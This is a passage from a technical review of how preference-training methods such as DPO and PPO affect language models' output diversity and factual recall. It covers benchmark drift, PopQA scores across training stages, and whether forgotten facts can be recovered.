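Win probability was highest when the likelihood of preferred responses was intermediate. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, a quadratic curve fitted the results with about 24% less error than a straight line for the 7B model and 26% less for the 35B model. A quadratic can never fit worse than a line, so this alone would be weak evidence of a peak. But Shi and colleagues also plotted each checkpoint by its likelihoods of preferred and rejected responses, and the best checkpoints were again in the middle, not where preferred responses were most likely and rejected ones least likely. Checkpoints with very large gaps between the two likelihoods tended to give worse answers, especially for DPO and IPO after 1,000 training steps. The pattern was similar against GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and two Llama 3 models.

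Adding a negative log-likelihood term to DPO rewards the model for keeping preferred responses likely. In experiments, the term barely changed the win probability when it barely changed the likelihood. When it did raise the likelihood, the increase could still lead to worse answers.

Shi and colleagues attribute the peak to output diversity. Within each method, runs with a lower likelihood produced more varied text across prompts, as measured by the number of distinct word sequences. They argue that some variety helps with unfamiliar prompts, but too much leads to text people don't want. They propose two warning signs that a run has gone too far.

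The first is a fall in entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread, over the model's ten most probable next tokens. Suppose the model is choosing between only two tokens, and the preferred one starts at 90%. The entropy is 0.47 bits. As training lowers the preferred token to 50%, the entropy rises to 1 bit, its maximum for two tokens. If the preferred token then drops to 10%, the entropy returns to 0.47 bits, but the other token is now at 90%. Entropy therefore starts to fall roughly when preferred tokens stop being the most probable. In the DPO and IPO runs, win probability often started to fall at the same point.

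In the hinge runs, by contrast, entropy kept rising while the combined probability of the top ten tokens fell, which is the second warning sign. If that probability drops from 99% to 90%, a model sampling from its full vocabulary will pick a token from outside the top ten about 20 times in a 200-token answer instead of twice. Shi and colleagues note that a distribution this flat can make a model switch languages mid-answer.

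Both signs were compared with win probability, and neither tests factual recall. A model could write livelier or stranger prose without any change in which facts it can state.

### Factual scores rose with likelihood

Shi and colleagues report a "clear trend" for models trained on UltraFeedback, in which a higher average log-likelihood of preferred responses goes with a higher F1 score on both Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The scores did not peak at an intermediate likelihood. They describe a trade-off between recalling facts and producing varied text. If they are right, a developer who stops training where win probability peaks loses some factual accuracy.

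The size of the trade-off is hard to judge because Shi and colleagues plot the scores but give no correlation coefficient or slope for the factual trend, though they do give coefficients for a separate test of answer length. The abstract of the version they published at the ICML conference in 2025 repeats the claim in nearly the same words, also without a number.

The plotted points are also less independent than they look. The p-values in the length test imply about 97 checkpoints for the 7B model and 49 for the 35B model. Because three methods at six settings make only 18 combinations, many of those checkpoints must come from the same runs. If the factual plots use similar checkpoints, a few unusual runs could account for much of the trend.

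### Why a correct answer can score 8.7%

Shi and colleagues give an example that shows how much F1 depends on style. One question asks where Dakar is located on the world map, and the reference answer is "Senegal". A model with a high likelihood for preferred responses answered "Senegal" and scored 100%. A model with a middling likelihood answered in two full sentences, which named Dakar as Senegal's capital and placed it in West Africa, on the Atlantic coast. This answer is correct and more informative, but it scored 8.7%. The usual scoring code drops "a", "an" and "the" before it counts words, which leaves 22. One of them, "Senegal", matches the reference. Precision is therefore $1/22$ and recall is 1, so

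$$F_1=\frac{2\times\frac{1}{22}\times 1}{\frac{1}{22}+1}=\frac{2}{23}\approx 8.7\%$$

If the reference is a single word and a correct answer of $n$ words contains it once, the score is $2/(n+1)$. A three-word answer gets 50%, and a nine-word answer gets 20%.

The TriviaQA example has the same problem. Asked how many Rings of Power there were, one model answered "20" and scored 100%. Another also answered 20, but listed how many went to the Elves, the Dwarves and the Men. That answer also has 22 words without the articles, so it also scored 8.7%. In both examples, the model with the lower likelihood still answered correctly.

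A shift in style alone could produce a large trend. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40% of the questions throughout training and gets no credit on the rest. At first it answers every question in one word, so its average F1 is 40%. Later it answers half of them in 22 words each, and its average falls to about 22%, although it hasn't forgotten anything.

Shi and colleagues recognised the problem and had GPT-4o grade the answers for correctness to check it. They gave it the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and it returned "Yes", "No" or "Unsure". The share of "Yes" grades was higher than the F1 scores, as one would expect if F1 was penalising correct sentences, but it followed a similar trend, rising with the likelihood of preferred responses.

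This is the best evidence that answer length isn't the whole explanation. But the check covered only Natural Questions, the 7B model and UltraFeedback, and Shi and colleagues don't say how much of the slope remained. They also don't report comparing GPT-4o's grades with human ones. Because only a grade of "Yes" counted, a model that declined more questions would score lower even if it had retained the same facts.

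The separate length test doesn't settle the question. Shi and colleagues found no significant correlation between likelihood and length in open-ended answers (−0.11 for the 7B model and 0.20 for the 35B model), but those answers could run to 2,048 tokens. A change from one word to 25 would hardly show up in that test, though it can cut the score on a factual question by more than 90%.

### Three explanations for the trend

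Models may recall facts better when preferred responses stay likely. Training that lowers the probability of preferred responses may also lower the probability of correct answers to unrelated questions, because both depend on many of the same weights. Under greedy decoding, the model would first lose facts for which the correct answer was only slightly more likely than the next one. If "Bush" has a probability of 35% and "Clinton" 30%, a small change could make "Clinton" the more likely answer, but the same change would not do so if the probabilities were 90% and 5%.

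Another possible explanation is that the models' answers got longer as the likelihood fell. The Dakar and Rings of Power examples fit this, but the GPT-4o check suggests it accounts for only part of the trend.

Another possibility is that checkpoints with a high likelihood of preferred responses retain more facts because training changed their weights less, even if likelihood itself has no effect on recall. This is an inference from the design of the experiment, and Shi and colleagues do not test it. The six settings of each method control how strongly the loss restrains the model. A model trained with IPO at $\tau=0.01$ has to reach a margin ten times as large as one trained at $\tau=0.1$, and it will usually have to change more to get there. The likelihood of preferred responses also tends to fall as DPO continues. The checkpoints with the highest likelihood may therefore mostly be early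 ones or ones from strongly restrained runs.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) gives some indirect support for this. It attributes part of the decline in general answer quality late in DPO-type training to weak constraints on how far the model can drift when it learns from stored pairs. The connection to recall of facts is still a guess.

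The difference matters in practice. If likelihood is only a marker, it could help a developer choose among existing checkpoints, but adding a term to the loss that raises it might do nothing for facts. Two tests would help separate the explanations:

| Source of the higher factual scores | Grading answers by meaning | Raising likelihood while distance from the reference model stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
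| Likelihood itself helps recall | trend remains | recall improves |
| Shorter answers | trend disappears | no change in graded recall |
| Less change to the model | trend remains | no change in recall |

The GPT-4o check is a limited version of the first test. The second test would need to change likelihood directly and measure recall. Shi and colleagues came close by adding the negative log-likelihood term at four strengths and three values of $\beta$, but they report its effects on win probability and diversity, not on the factual questions. Their experiment would also need to measure distance from the reference model separately, because in Cho and colleagues' extreme test, the same term made preferred responses much more likely while moving the model *further* away.

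Tracking individual facts would also help, since Shi and colleagues report only average scores. Recording when the model first gave a wrong answer to each question it had initially answered correctly would show whether the failures followed the fall in likelihood or some other change.

No one appears to have independently replicated the factual result. Later work has mostly tried to stop the likelihood of preferred responses from falling and measured outcomes other than factual recall. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a term that maintains the total length-adjusted probability of the preferred and rejected responses, and examines which tokens gain or lose probability. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, an ICLR 2026 submission, proposes a loss that reduces the fall in preferred likelihood late in training and tests it on reasoning tasks.

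### The Differential Information Distribution

In *Differential Information*, Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) propose a theoretical reason why likelihood and factual performance might be connected. They suggest that training on instruction-following data spreads a model's probability over more responses, while a model does better on factual questions when it concentrates probability on a few.

Their starting point is to treat training as a Bayesian update. The reference model's probabilities are the prior, and the trained model's are what the prior becomes after learning some information $X$, such as "the response is safe". By Bayes' rule,

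$$\pi_\theta(y)=\frac{P(X\mid y)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{P(X)}$$

Here $P(X\mid y)$ is the probability that response $y$ has the property $X$. Rearranging the formula shows that it is proportional to $\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, the ratio $\rho(y)$ that also appears in the DPO loss. Won and colleagues rescale these ratios so that they sum to one:

$$q(y)=\frac{\rho(y)}{\sum_{y'}\rho(y')}$$

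The Differential Information Distribution (DID), $q$, gives the most weight to the responses whose probability grew by the largest factor during training. If training made safe text more likely, $q$ is a distribution over safe text.

The entropy of this distribution measures how widely the new information is spread. Won and colleagues give George Washington's birthplace as an example of low-entropy information, since only a small set of texts contains it. Information about how to follow instructions well has high entropy because a great many texts show it.

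They then claim that the entropy indicates what training did to the model. If training *sharpens* the model, so that its favourite responses become more probable, the entropy of the DID should be lower than that of the reference model. If training *smooths* the model by spreading probability more evenly, the entropy should be higher. A model with only three possible responses illustrates both cases:

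| Response | Reference | After sharpening | DID for sharpening | After smoothing | DID for smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 80% | 63% | 45% | 19% |
| B | 30% | 18% | 28% | 35% | 30% |
| C | 10% | 2% | 9% | 20% | 51% |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 1.05 | 1.02 |

A nat is the unit of entropy calculated with the natural logarithm. The DID's entropy is slightly below the reference model's after sharpening and above it after smoothing, as claimed.

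They use this to explain likelihood displacement, the fall in the probability of preferred responses. Preferred responses, like A, often already had a high probability under the reference model. Smoothing lowers the probability of such responses even when the model is learning correctly from the data. On this account, the fall is a normal part of learning a broad skill, and data that ranked responses purely by factual correctness should cause sharpening instead.

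Won and colleagues describe the link between entropy and smoothing as qualitative, and it isn't a theorem. It assumes that text the reference model almost never produces remains very unlikely after training. Suppose the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%, and training changes them to 45%, 44% and 11%. The model is now smoother, but the DID puts 86% of its weight on the third response, so the DID's entropy is only 0.50 nats, below the reference model's 0.74. The assumption is meant to exclude cases like this, but whether real preference training avoids them is an empirical question.

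### Tests of the entropy account

Won and colleagues first used the model Mistral 7B v0.3 to estimate the entropy of what a model learns from two instruction-following datasets. For UltraFeedback, they estimated between 464 and 696 nats, depending on $\beta$, while the reference model's entropy was below 375. For Magpie-Pro, a dataset of synthetic prompts and responses, they estimated between 694 and 882 nats, while the reference model's entropy was below 420. The likelihood of preferred responses fell during DPO on both datasets. This fits the account, but both datasets cover general instruction following, so the experiment doesn't show that data about facts would have the opposite effect.

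They next needed a method that sharpens the model. They tried DPO-Positive and another existing remedy for displacement, but the first didn't widen the margin as well as DPO and the second was unstable on large datasets. So they designed DPO-PG, for "projected gradient", whose weight update is

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\left(g_w-\frac{\max(0,\;g_w\cdot g_l)}{\|g_l\|^2}\,g_l\right)$$

Here $g_w$ and $g_l$ are again the gradients for the preferred and rejected responses. DPO-PG moves along $g_w$ after removing any part that would also raise the rejected response's log-probability. In the two-weight example from the discussion of displacement, where $g_w=(1,0)$ and $g_l=(2,1)$, an ordinary DPO step lowered both log-probabilities. The DPO-PG step is $(1,0)-0.4\times(2,1)=(0.2,-0.4)$. Up to the learning rate, it raises the preferred response's log-probability by 0.2 and leaves the rejected one's unchanged,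 so the margin still grows.

Won and colleagues compared DPO with DPO-PG on Magpie-Pro and on Magpie-G27, a similar dataset with responses from Gemma 2 27B. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult open-ended prompts on which another model judges the answers. The results for Mistral 7B were:

| Method | Magpie-Pro: DID entropy | Magpie-Pro: Arena-Hard | Magpie-G27: DID entropy | Magpie-G27: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
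| DPO, $\beta=0.2$ | 426 | 18.5% | 463 | 30.0% |
| DPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 236 | 23.4% | 434 | 27.7% |
| DPO, $\beta=0.05$ | 376 | 22.4% | 421 | 27.0% |
| DPO, $\beta=0.02$ | 334 | 20.1% | 651 | 25.4% |
| DPO-PG | 264 | 19.6% | 324 | 24.0% |

DPO-PG generally had lower entropy and a lower win rate than DPO, as Won and colleagues predicted. The gap in win rate was wider with the larger model, Gemma 2 9B, on Magpie-Pro, where DPO-PG's win rate was 24.9% and the DPO runs' were 33.8% to 36.7%.

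Among the DPO runs, however, the one with the highest entropy had the lowest win rate on both datasets. The best run on Magpie-Pro had the lowest entropy of all, at 236 nats. Won and colleagues treat that estimate as an outlier because the auxiliary model they trained to measure entropy behaved as their theory requires on only 28% of prompts. Excluding it is reasonable, but such a low rate also shows how fragile these estimates can be. The table is better evidence of a difference between two training methods than of a general relationship between entropy and quality.

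On what they call "knowledge-intensive" question answering, the order reversed and DPO-PG did better than DPO. They report this as a mean reciprocal rank over eight benchmarks, which is the average of 1 divided by a method's rank on each. A method that comes first by a tenth of a point on every benchmark gets the same perfect score as one that comes first by ten points, so the measure doesn't show how much better DPO-PG was.

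The benchmarks are also poor tests of factual recall. GSM8K tests mathematics, and BoolQ supplies a passage with each question. PIQA, SIQA and HellaSwag mostly test common sense about objects, social situations and what happens next. MMLU and the two ARC science tests come closest to testing recall, but they are multiple-choice.

Won and colleagues revised the paper in October 2025 under the title *Differential Information Distribution*, adding experiments with Qwen3 4B. They kept the claim in the abstract that low-entropy information benefits knowledge-intensive question answering, while high-entropy information improves open-ended instruction following.

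DPO-PG could help explain the trend Shi and colleagues found. In ordinary DPO, preferred responses usually become less likely as the model moves away from the reference model, so the effects of likelihood and distance are hard to separate. With DPO-PG, their likelihood rises as training continues. Scores on Natural Questions and TriviaQA should therefore hold steady or improve over the five epochs Won and colleagues trained for if likelihood itself helps recall, but get worse if distance matters instead.

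## How much factual knowledge do models lose in practice?

In most published measurements, preference training changes factual recall by a few percentage points or less, and some scores rise. Larger losses appear mainly in averages that mix facts with mathematics, coding and writing style, so those averages don't reliably show how many facts a model has lost. The main exception is a Llama model that scored ten points lower on a closed-book test after further preference training, though a change in answer format may explain part of the drop.

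### The alignment tax in InstructGPT

InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions, made this kind of loss widely known. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described training it with SFT on human demonstrations and then PPO against a reward model of human preferences. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, but it did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, a loss the paper called an "alignment tax".

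Scores fell most clearly on SQuAD, DROP, HellaSwag and French-to-English translation. SQuAD and DROP contain questions about a passage in the prompt, and DROP often requires counting or arithmetic as well. In HellaSwag, the model chooses which of four endings best continues a description of an everyday scene.

To reduce the losses, Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary pretraining into PPO:

$$J_{\text{PPO-ptx}}(\theta)=J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

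The first term is the usual reward minus the KL penalty. The second rewards the model for predicting text from the pretraining collection, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. With this change, the model scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag and recovered part of the loss on the other three tests. Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well and did not remove the losses even at 100 times the usual strength. One likely reason is that the penalty covers only the prompts in preference training, whereas pretraining text covers nearly everything the model has learned.

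None of the four tests is closed-book. InstructGPT could have lost points because it became worse at reading passages or stopped copying the style of the worked examples in the prompt. The alignment tax is therefore good evidence that preference training can harm earlier abilities, but we can't infer much from it about whether InstructGPT lost factual knowledge.

### Drift in seven models

*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT and DPO on a much wider range of abilities, using three Qwen, two Llama and two Gemma models with between 4 and 80 billion parameters. The developers had already fine-tuned all seven models, so the study measures the effect of *further* training. The starting scores already reflect any facts lost during the earlier fine-tuning.

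They trained each model separately on legal and medical data. The SFT sets had 60,000 examples, half of them from the specialist field, and the DPO sets had 126,000 preference pairs, 40% of them specialist. Every run made one pass through its data. They then tested the models on material from 28 benchmarks and expressed each change relative to the starting score:

$$\text{drift}=\frac{\text{score after}-\text{score before}}{\text{score before}}$$

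A fall from 50% to 48% is thus a drift of −4%.

Average drift was about −2.4% under DPO and −12.7% under SFT. These runs used different data and learning rates, so Thede and colleagues also ran DPO with the same number of examples, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size as SFT, and its drift was still only −2.7%. The appendix gives the SFT figure as "up to" −12.7%, so it may be closer to a worst case than an average, but the gap is large either way.

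On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, the seven models gained an average of 4.3% under DPO and 2.3% under SFT, so DPO's smaller drift can't be explained simply by the models learning less. But the DPO runs may have included some SFT. The training settings include an "RPO α" of 0.2, which in common training software adds a small SFT term on the preferred responses, although the paper's formula has no such term.

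The averages also cover far more than knowledge. Here are some results for SFT on the legal data, averaged over the models in each family:

| Ability or habit | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Parametric knowledge" | stable | −4.3% | −11.3% |
| Length of answers | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Use of bullets, tables and emojis | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |
| Coverage of the expected content | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
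| Following instructions | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |

The largest changes are in style. Gemma's answers became much shorter and plainer, which counts as forgetting in the average even though some users might welcome it.

Even the "parametric knowledge" row only partly measures factual knowledge. Two of its six benchmarks test mathematics and two test coding. The other two are PopQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Thede and colleagues found that mathematics and code accounted for most of the loss under SFT, and that the category as a whole lost little under DPO.

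The DPO result is stronger evidence that models keep their general competence than that they keep obscure facts. If the six benchmarks count equally, a 10% relative drop in the PopQA score would lower the category by only 1.7%. Thede and colleagues don't discuss PopQA separately. They single out one MMLU-Pro result, for the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose score rose by 0.4% after training on legal data while its multilingual performance fell by 16.4%.

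Another drawback of relative drift for factual tests is that it depends on the starting score. Losing one percentage point is a drift of −5% for a model that starts at 20% on PopQA, but −1.25% for one that starts at 80%. As Thede and colleagues acknowledge, this makes stronger models look more stable even when they lose the same number of correct answers.

### Later stages and attempts to limit drift

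Running DPO after SFT reversed some of the damage. For the Llama models, drift went from −13.5% to −1.7% in instruction following and from −14.1% to +4.8% in coverage. Mathematics scores also partly recovered, but coding results were less consistent. Thede and colleagues warn that some of the recovery could be superficial, for instance if a model covers more of the expected content by padding its answers. They do not report whether DPO restored any factual answers that SFT had removed.

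The same study also included online RL runs, using GRPO with a legal reward model on three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. Average drift was about −4%, close to that of DPO. Knowledge and reasoning declined slightly, and the clearest losses were in the Llama model's ability to follow instructions and keep to required formats. These were preliminary runs on about 41,000 legal examples, so they are weak evidence about online RL in general.

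Changing the training data did not reliably reduce the declines. When Thede and colleagues replaced the legal mixture with general data of the same size, some abilities declined less and others more. Removing the general examples from the legal mixture had similarly mixed effects.

Results were clearer for two methods that restrict how much the weights change: model merging, which averages the weights of the trained and starting models, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights instead of all the original ones. Both reduced drift, but the models also improved less on legal tasks. The outcome depended on how strongly the method restricted the change, and no setting removed the trade-off.

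### Scores after each training stage

Training reports for open models are more useful for measuring changes in factual knowledge, because some give PopQA scores after each stage. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes training three Llama 3.1 base models with SFT, then DPO, then RL with automatic checks on mathematics and instruction following. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the same sequence for a 7-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

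| Model | PopQA: SFT | PopQA: DPO | PopQA: RL | MMLU: SFT | MMLU: DPO | MMLU: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 48.6 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 78.9 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 | 84.4 | 86.6 | 87.0 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 20.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.8 |

DPO barely changed the PopQA scores of the smallest and largest Tülu models, but the 70B model lost 2.3 points, only about 5% of its score. If the test used all of PopQA's roughly 14,300 questions, the model got about 330 fewer right, which is too many to put down to chance. RL then changed the Tülu scores by at most 0.2 points.

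The 70B results also suggest that MMLU is a poor substitute for a test of factual recall. At the stage where PopQA fell by 2.3 points, MMLU rose by 4.4 and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose by 12.2. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions, so better reasoning could have raised their scores even as they lost some facts.

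Olmo 3's PopQA score rose by 3.9 points under DPO and then fell by one point under RL. The model reasoned before answering, so DPO may have helped it use facts it already had. The model may also have learned new facts, because the preferred responses came from a much larger Qwen model. Ettinger and colleagues found that further SFT on the Qwen model's responses made Olmo worse overall, but DPO improved it when they paired such responses with much weaker ones.

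Multiple-choice results for a smaller model also suggest modest changes. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports scores for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model before and after DPO on five public preference datasets. The model's MMLU score was 40.6% after SFT and between 40.2% and 41.8% after DPO. Its MMLU-Pro score was 13.0% before DPO and between 12.8% and 14.3% after. Guessing among MMLU-Pro's ten options would earn about 10%, so the model had little measurable knowledge to lose on that test.

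### A ten-point drop on PopQA

One model in the Tülu 3 comparisons lost much more. NVIDIA made Nemotron 70B by training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct further, using online RL with a reward model of human preferences. Lambert and colleagues measured both models:

| Test | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Nemotron 70B |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 46.4 | 36.4 |
| MMLU | 85.3 | 83.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.4 | 66.1 |

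AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model prefers a model's answers to a reference model's. Nemotron's win rate doubled, while its PopQA score fell by more than a fifth.

Part of that drop may come from answer format. The PopQA prompt contained 15 worked examples, and Lambert and colleagues list the scoring method as exact match. A model trained to write fuller answers might ignore the examples' short style and have correct answers marked wrong. Lambert and colleagues attribute many of the lowest scores to repetitive output or failures to follow that kind of formatting, but they do not say whether this applies to Nemotron on PopQA. Grading the same answers by meaning would show how much of the ten-point drop remains.

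Different fine-tuning recipes can also produce very different scores from the same pretrained model. Tülu 3 8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model, but they scored 29.1% and 20.2% on PopQA. This nearly nine-point gap is wider than the change at any single stage in the earlier table. It could come from facts that Meta's training lost, facts that the Tülu data taught, or how well each model copied the examples in the prompt. The Tülu stage scores don't show which explanation is right, because the first score was measured after SFT, with no base-model score for comparison.

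The small changes in the stage table may also reflect careful tuning. Lambert and colleagues included PopQA in the tests they used to choose data and settings, and they aimed to improve their target skills without much harm to others. Ettinger and colleagues likewise compared learning rates and dataset sizes on their own test suite, and found it important to stop DPO early. If a run had damaged recall badly, its developers would probably have changed the recipe before release. The published scores therefore show that preference training can leave recall almost unchanged, but careless training may reduce it more.

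### Crowded neurons after DPO

Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, examined how DPO affects knowledge in models trained with a less carefully tuned pipeline. In one test, they trained models on mathematics with SFT and DPO, then checked their answers to commonsense questions as a proxy for pretrained knowledge. In another, they fine-tuned models on the commonsense material first, then trained them to follow instructions, to see whether they kept what they had learned in the earlier fine-tuning.

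DPO reportedly makes models forget knowledge and give overly long answers. On AlpacaEval 2, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's answers were on average about 70% longer after DPO than after SFT. Such an increase in length could also lower scores on tests designed for short answers, even if the model has lost no knowledge.

Yang, Jia and colleagues trace the forgetting to damage in the weights. They treat each column of a weight matrix as a "neuron", scale it to length one to get $\hat w_i$, and measure how crowded the directions are:

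$$\text{HE}=\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{1}{\|\hat w_i-\hat w_j\|}$$

This quantity, called hyperspherical energy, rises as neurons point in more similar directions. Two neurons at right angles have an energy of 1.4, while two that are 30 degrees apart have 3.9. Neurons that point in similar directions do overlapping work. Earlier research suggested that the angles between neurons store some of a model's knowledge.

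In their measurements, SFT lowered the energy and DPO raised it. A smaller $\beta$, which weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference model, led to a larger rise. They therefore designed a method that rotates all the neurons in a matrix together and changes their lengths, but keeps the angles between them fixed. It trains 0.015% as many parameters as ordinary DPO, and they report that it reduces forgetting and overlong answers.

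The evidence linking crowded neurons to lost facts is still indirect. The energy measurements come from attention weights in the first two layers, a small part of the network. The new method also allows far less change to the model than ordinary DPO, so it could preserve knowledge for that reason even if the angles store nothing. The test questions concern common sense more than specific facts, so lower scores would be weak evidence that a model had forgotten names or dates.

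### The Thomson report

Thomson Reuters left out a separate SFT stage when it built its own model, because SFT quickly degraded general ability in its trials, even with a broad mixture of data (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026, *Thomson*). The team started from open Qwen models with 35 and 397 billion parameters, trained them on 200 billion tokens that included legal, tax and news material, merged the result with the earlier weights, and finished with DPO and RL. DPO and RL were the most robust of the training steps, provided the preference data and training tasks were good.

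This is useful evidence from a much larger model, but it doesn't independently confirm CapTrack, because the two papers share three authors and Chen and colleagues cite CapTrack when they explain the decision. Their DPO loss also includes an SFT term on the preferred responses, like the negative log-likelihood remedy for likelihood displacement. They give this term a high weight on datasets where a response must match strict facts or a fixed format, and a low or zero weight where the preference is about style or refusing harmful requests. They therefore found a combination of DPO and SFT more robust than SFT alone.

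They say their training almost completely eliminates the forgetting common in specialised models. Their "factuality" scores are more mixed:

| Model size | Original Qwen model | After value changes only | Final Thomson model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 76.2 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| Small | 58.8 | 59.3 | 61.1 |

The middle column gives scores for models that Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London altered to answer politically contested questions differently, using a direct edit to the weights followed by DPO. The large model lost 4.5 points in factuality and the small one gained half a point. The edit and DPO were applied together, so we can't tell from these scores which one lowered the large model's result. The final models also went through continued pretraining and RL, so their scores are even weaker evidence about DPO alone.

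### Facts compared with general ability

Averages can hide both losses and gains, so Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) tracked individual questions in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They counted a question as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before a training stage and incorrectly afterwards, and as a gain if the reverse happened. They tested almost 30 pairings of a model and a training method on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks.

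Lucky guesses would inflate such counts. Suppose a model scores 60% both before and after training on questions with four options. If it guesses whenever it doesn't know, one guess succeeds for every three that fail, so 40% wrong answers imply another 13.3% that were right by luck. After training, the model has a 40% chance of answering a question wrong, so luck alone would turn $0.133\times0.40=5.3\%$ of the questions from right to wrong. Harmon and colleagues subtract this amount from the observed losses and make the same correction for gains.

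With that correction, turning a base model into an instruction-following one caused low to moderate forgetting overall. Forgetting was highest on questions about culture and general knowledge, while mathematics improved substantially. Reasoning training that started from base models similarly produced large gains in mathematics and logic, with moderate forgetting of knowledge and large forgetting in the culture category. Larger models generally forgot less.

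In CapTrack, by contrast, mathematics and coding accounted for most of the knowledge category's losses under SFT. The models' starting points probably explain much of the difference. A base model is often poor at working through a mathematics problem on request, so fine-tuning can improve this a lot. The models in CapTrack had already made those gains and could lose them. Models learn facts mostly in pretraining, so fine-tuning has less to add.

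Harmon and colleagues' results do not isolate the effect of preference training, since the instruction-tuned models had usually been through both SFT and some form of preference optimisation. Their correction also assumes that a model either always answers a question correctly or picks each option with equal probability. They sampled answers with some randomness, so a model that only moderately favours the right answer could get it right once and wrong the next time, with no change in its knowledge. They also note that a newly wrong answer may mean that the fact has become harder to elicit, not that it has been lost.

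The best evidence on how preference training affects factual knowledge is still the PopQA scores from before and after DPO, which changed by between −2.3 and +3.9 points. These are net changes, so the 70B Tülu model's 2.3-point drop could mean that it forgot 2.3% of the answers and gained none, or that it forgot 8% and gained 5.7%. Applying the question-by-question count to PopQA would distinguish these cases and also identify which facts to look for in the weights.

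## Are forgotten facts erased or only harder to reach?

Many forgotten facts are only harder to reach, at least early in training. In several experiments with SFT, models stopped giving correct answers that their weights still held, and researchers recovered most of them with a different prompt, brief retraining or a small edit to the weights. Longer training gradually erases some facts. There is less evidence on preference training, because none of these experiments tried to recover facts lost during DPO or a similar method.

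### Recovery with a different prompt

The easiest way to test whether a fact is erased or only harder to reach is to ask for it in a different way. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan showed in 2024 that a different prompt can restore abilities that a model seems to have lost in fine-tuning. Their explanation, as Chen, Wang and colleagues summarise it in *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), is that fine-tuning makes the model more likely to treat a prompt as one of the tasks in the fine-tuning data. A model fine-tuned on medical exam questions might then treat a trivia question as another exam question.

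Chen, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice medical questions, with an explanation in each target answer. The model's exact-match score on TriviaQA fell from 65.0% to 44.0%. They then took 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning but not after, and asked them again with four worked examples in the prompt. The fine-tuned model answered 90% of them correctly.

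That doesn't mean 90% of the facts had been out of reach, because in 77% of the 300 cases the fine-tuned model's first answer was too long or had the wrong format for exact match, and may well have contained the right name already. If the new prompt fixed all 232 of those, it must also have fixed 38 others, though exact match had wrongly rejected some of these too. The 30 questions that the model still got wrong could involve erased facts, facts that need a better prompt, or lucky guesses by the original model.

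In a separate check that didn't depend on how the model phrased its answer, Chen, Wang and colleagues found that the correct answer's first token was the model's most probable token almost as often after fine-tuning as before.

### Recovery by brief retraining

Invented facts allow a stricter test, because researchers know exactly what the model has seen. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on statements about 100,000 fictional people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer. They taught it to answer questions about those people, then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 steps of that last stage, its accuracy on questions about the original people dropped from nearly 100% to about 10%.

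They then took copies of the model from many points in training, retrained each one for a single pass on half of the original questions, and tested it on the other half. A model that had lost the test answers should have scored close to zero, because the retraining didn't include them. But accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps, and to 96% for the copy from the end of training, which got only 10 to 20% of the old questions right without retraining.

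So the weights had kept nearly all the facts, but the model had stopped using them to answer. Zheng and colleagues call this a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply stored knowledge to a task. They found that the first 150 steps changed the weights along much the same directions as the earlier question-answering stage, and concluded that these steps mostly undid that stage. Later steps moved the lowest layers, which are closest to the input, in quite different directions.

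This suggested freezing the lowest layers during the last stage, which raised final accuracy on the old facts from 11% to 44% while the model still learned over 99% of the new ones. Several established methods for preventing forgetting reached at most 23% when the model learned the new facts equally well. But brief retraining could recover 96%, so freezing still left many stored facts out of reach. Mixing in a fifth of the old questions worked better than freezing, reaching 77%.

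### How facts can return without retraining

In that experiment, the old facts returned only after some training on similar questions. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a case where old facts return while the model trains only on new ones, and explained why.

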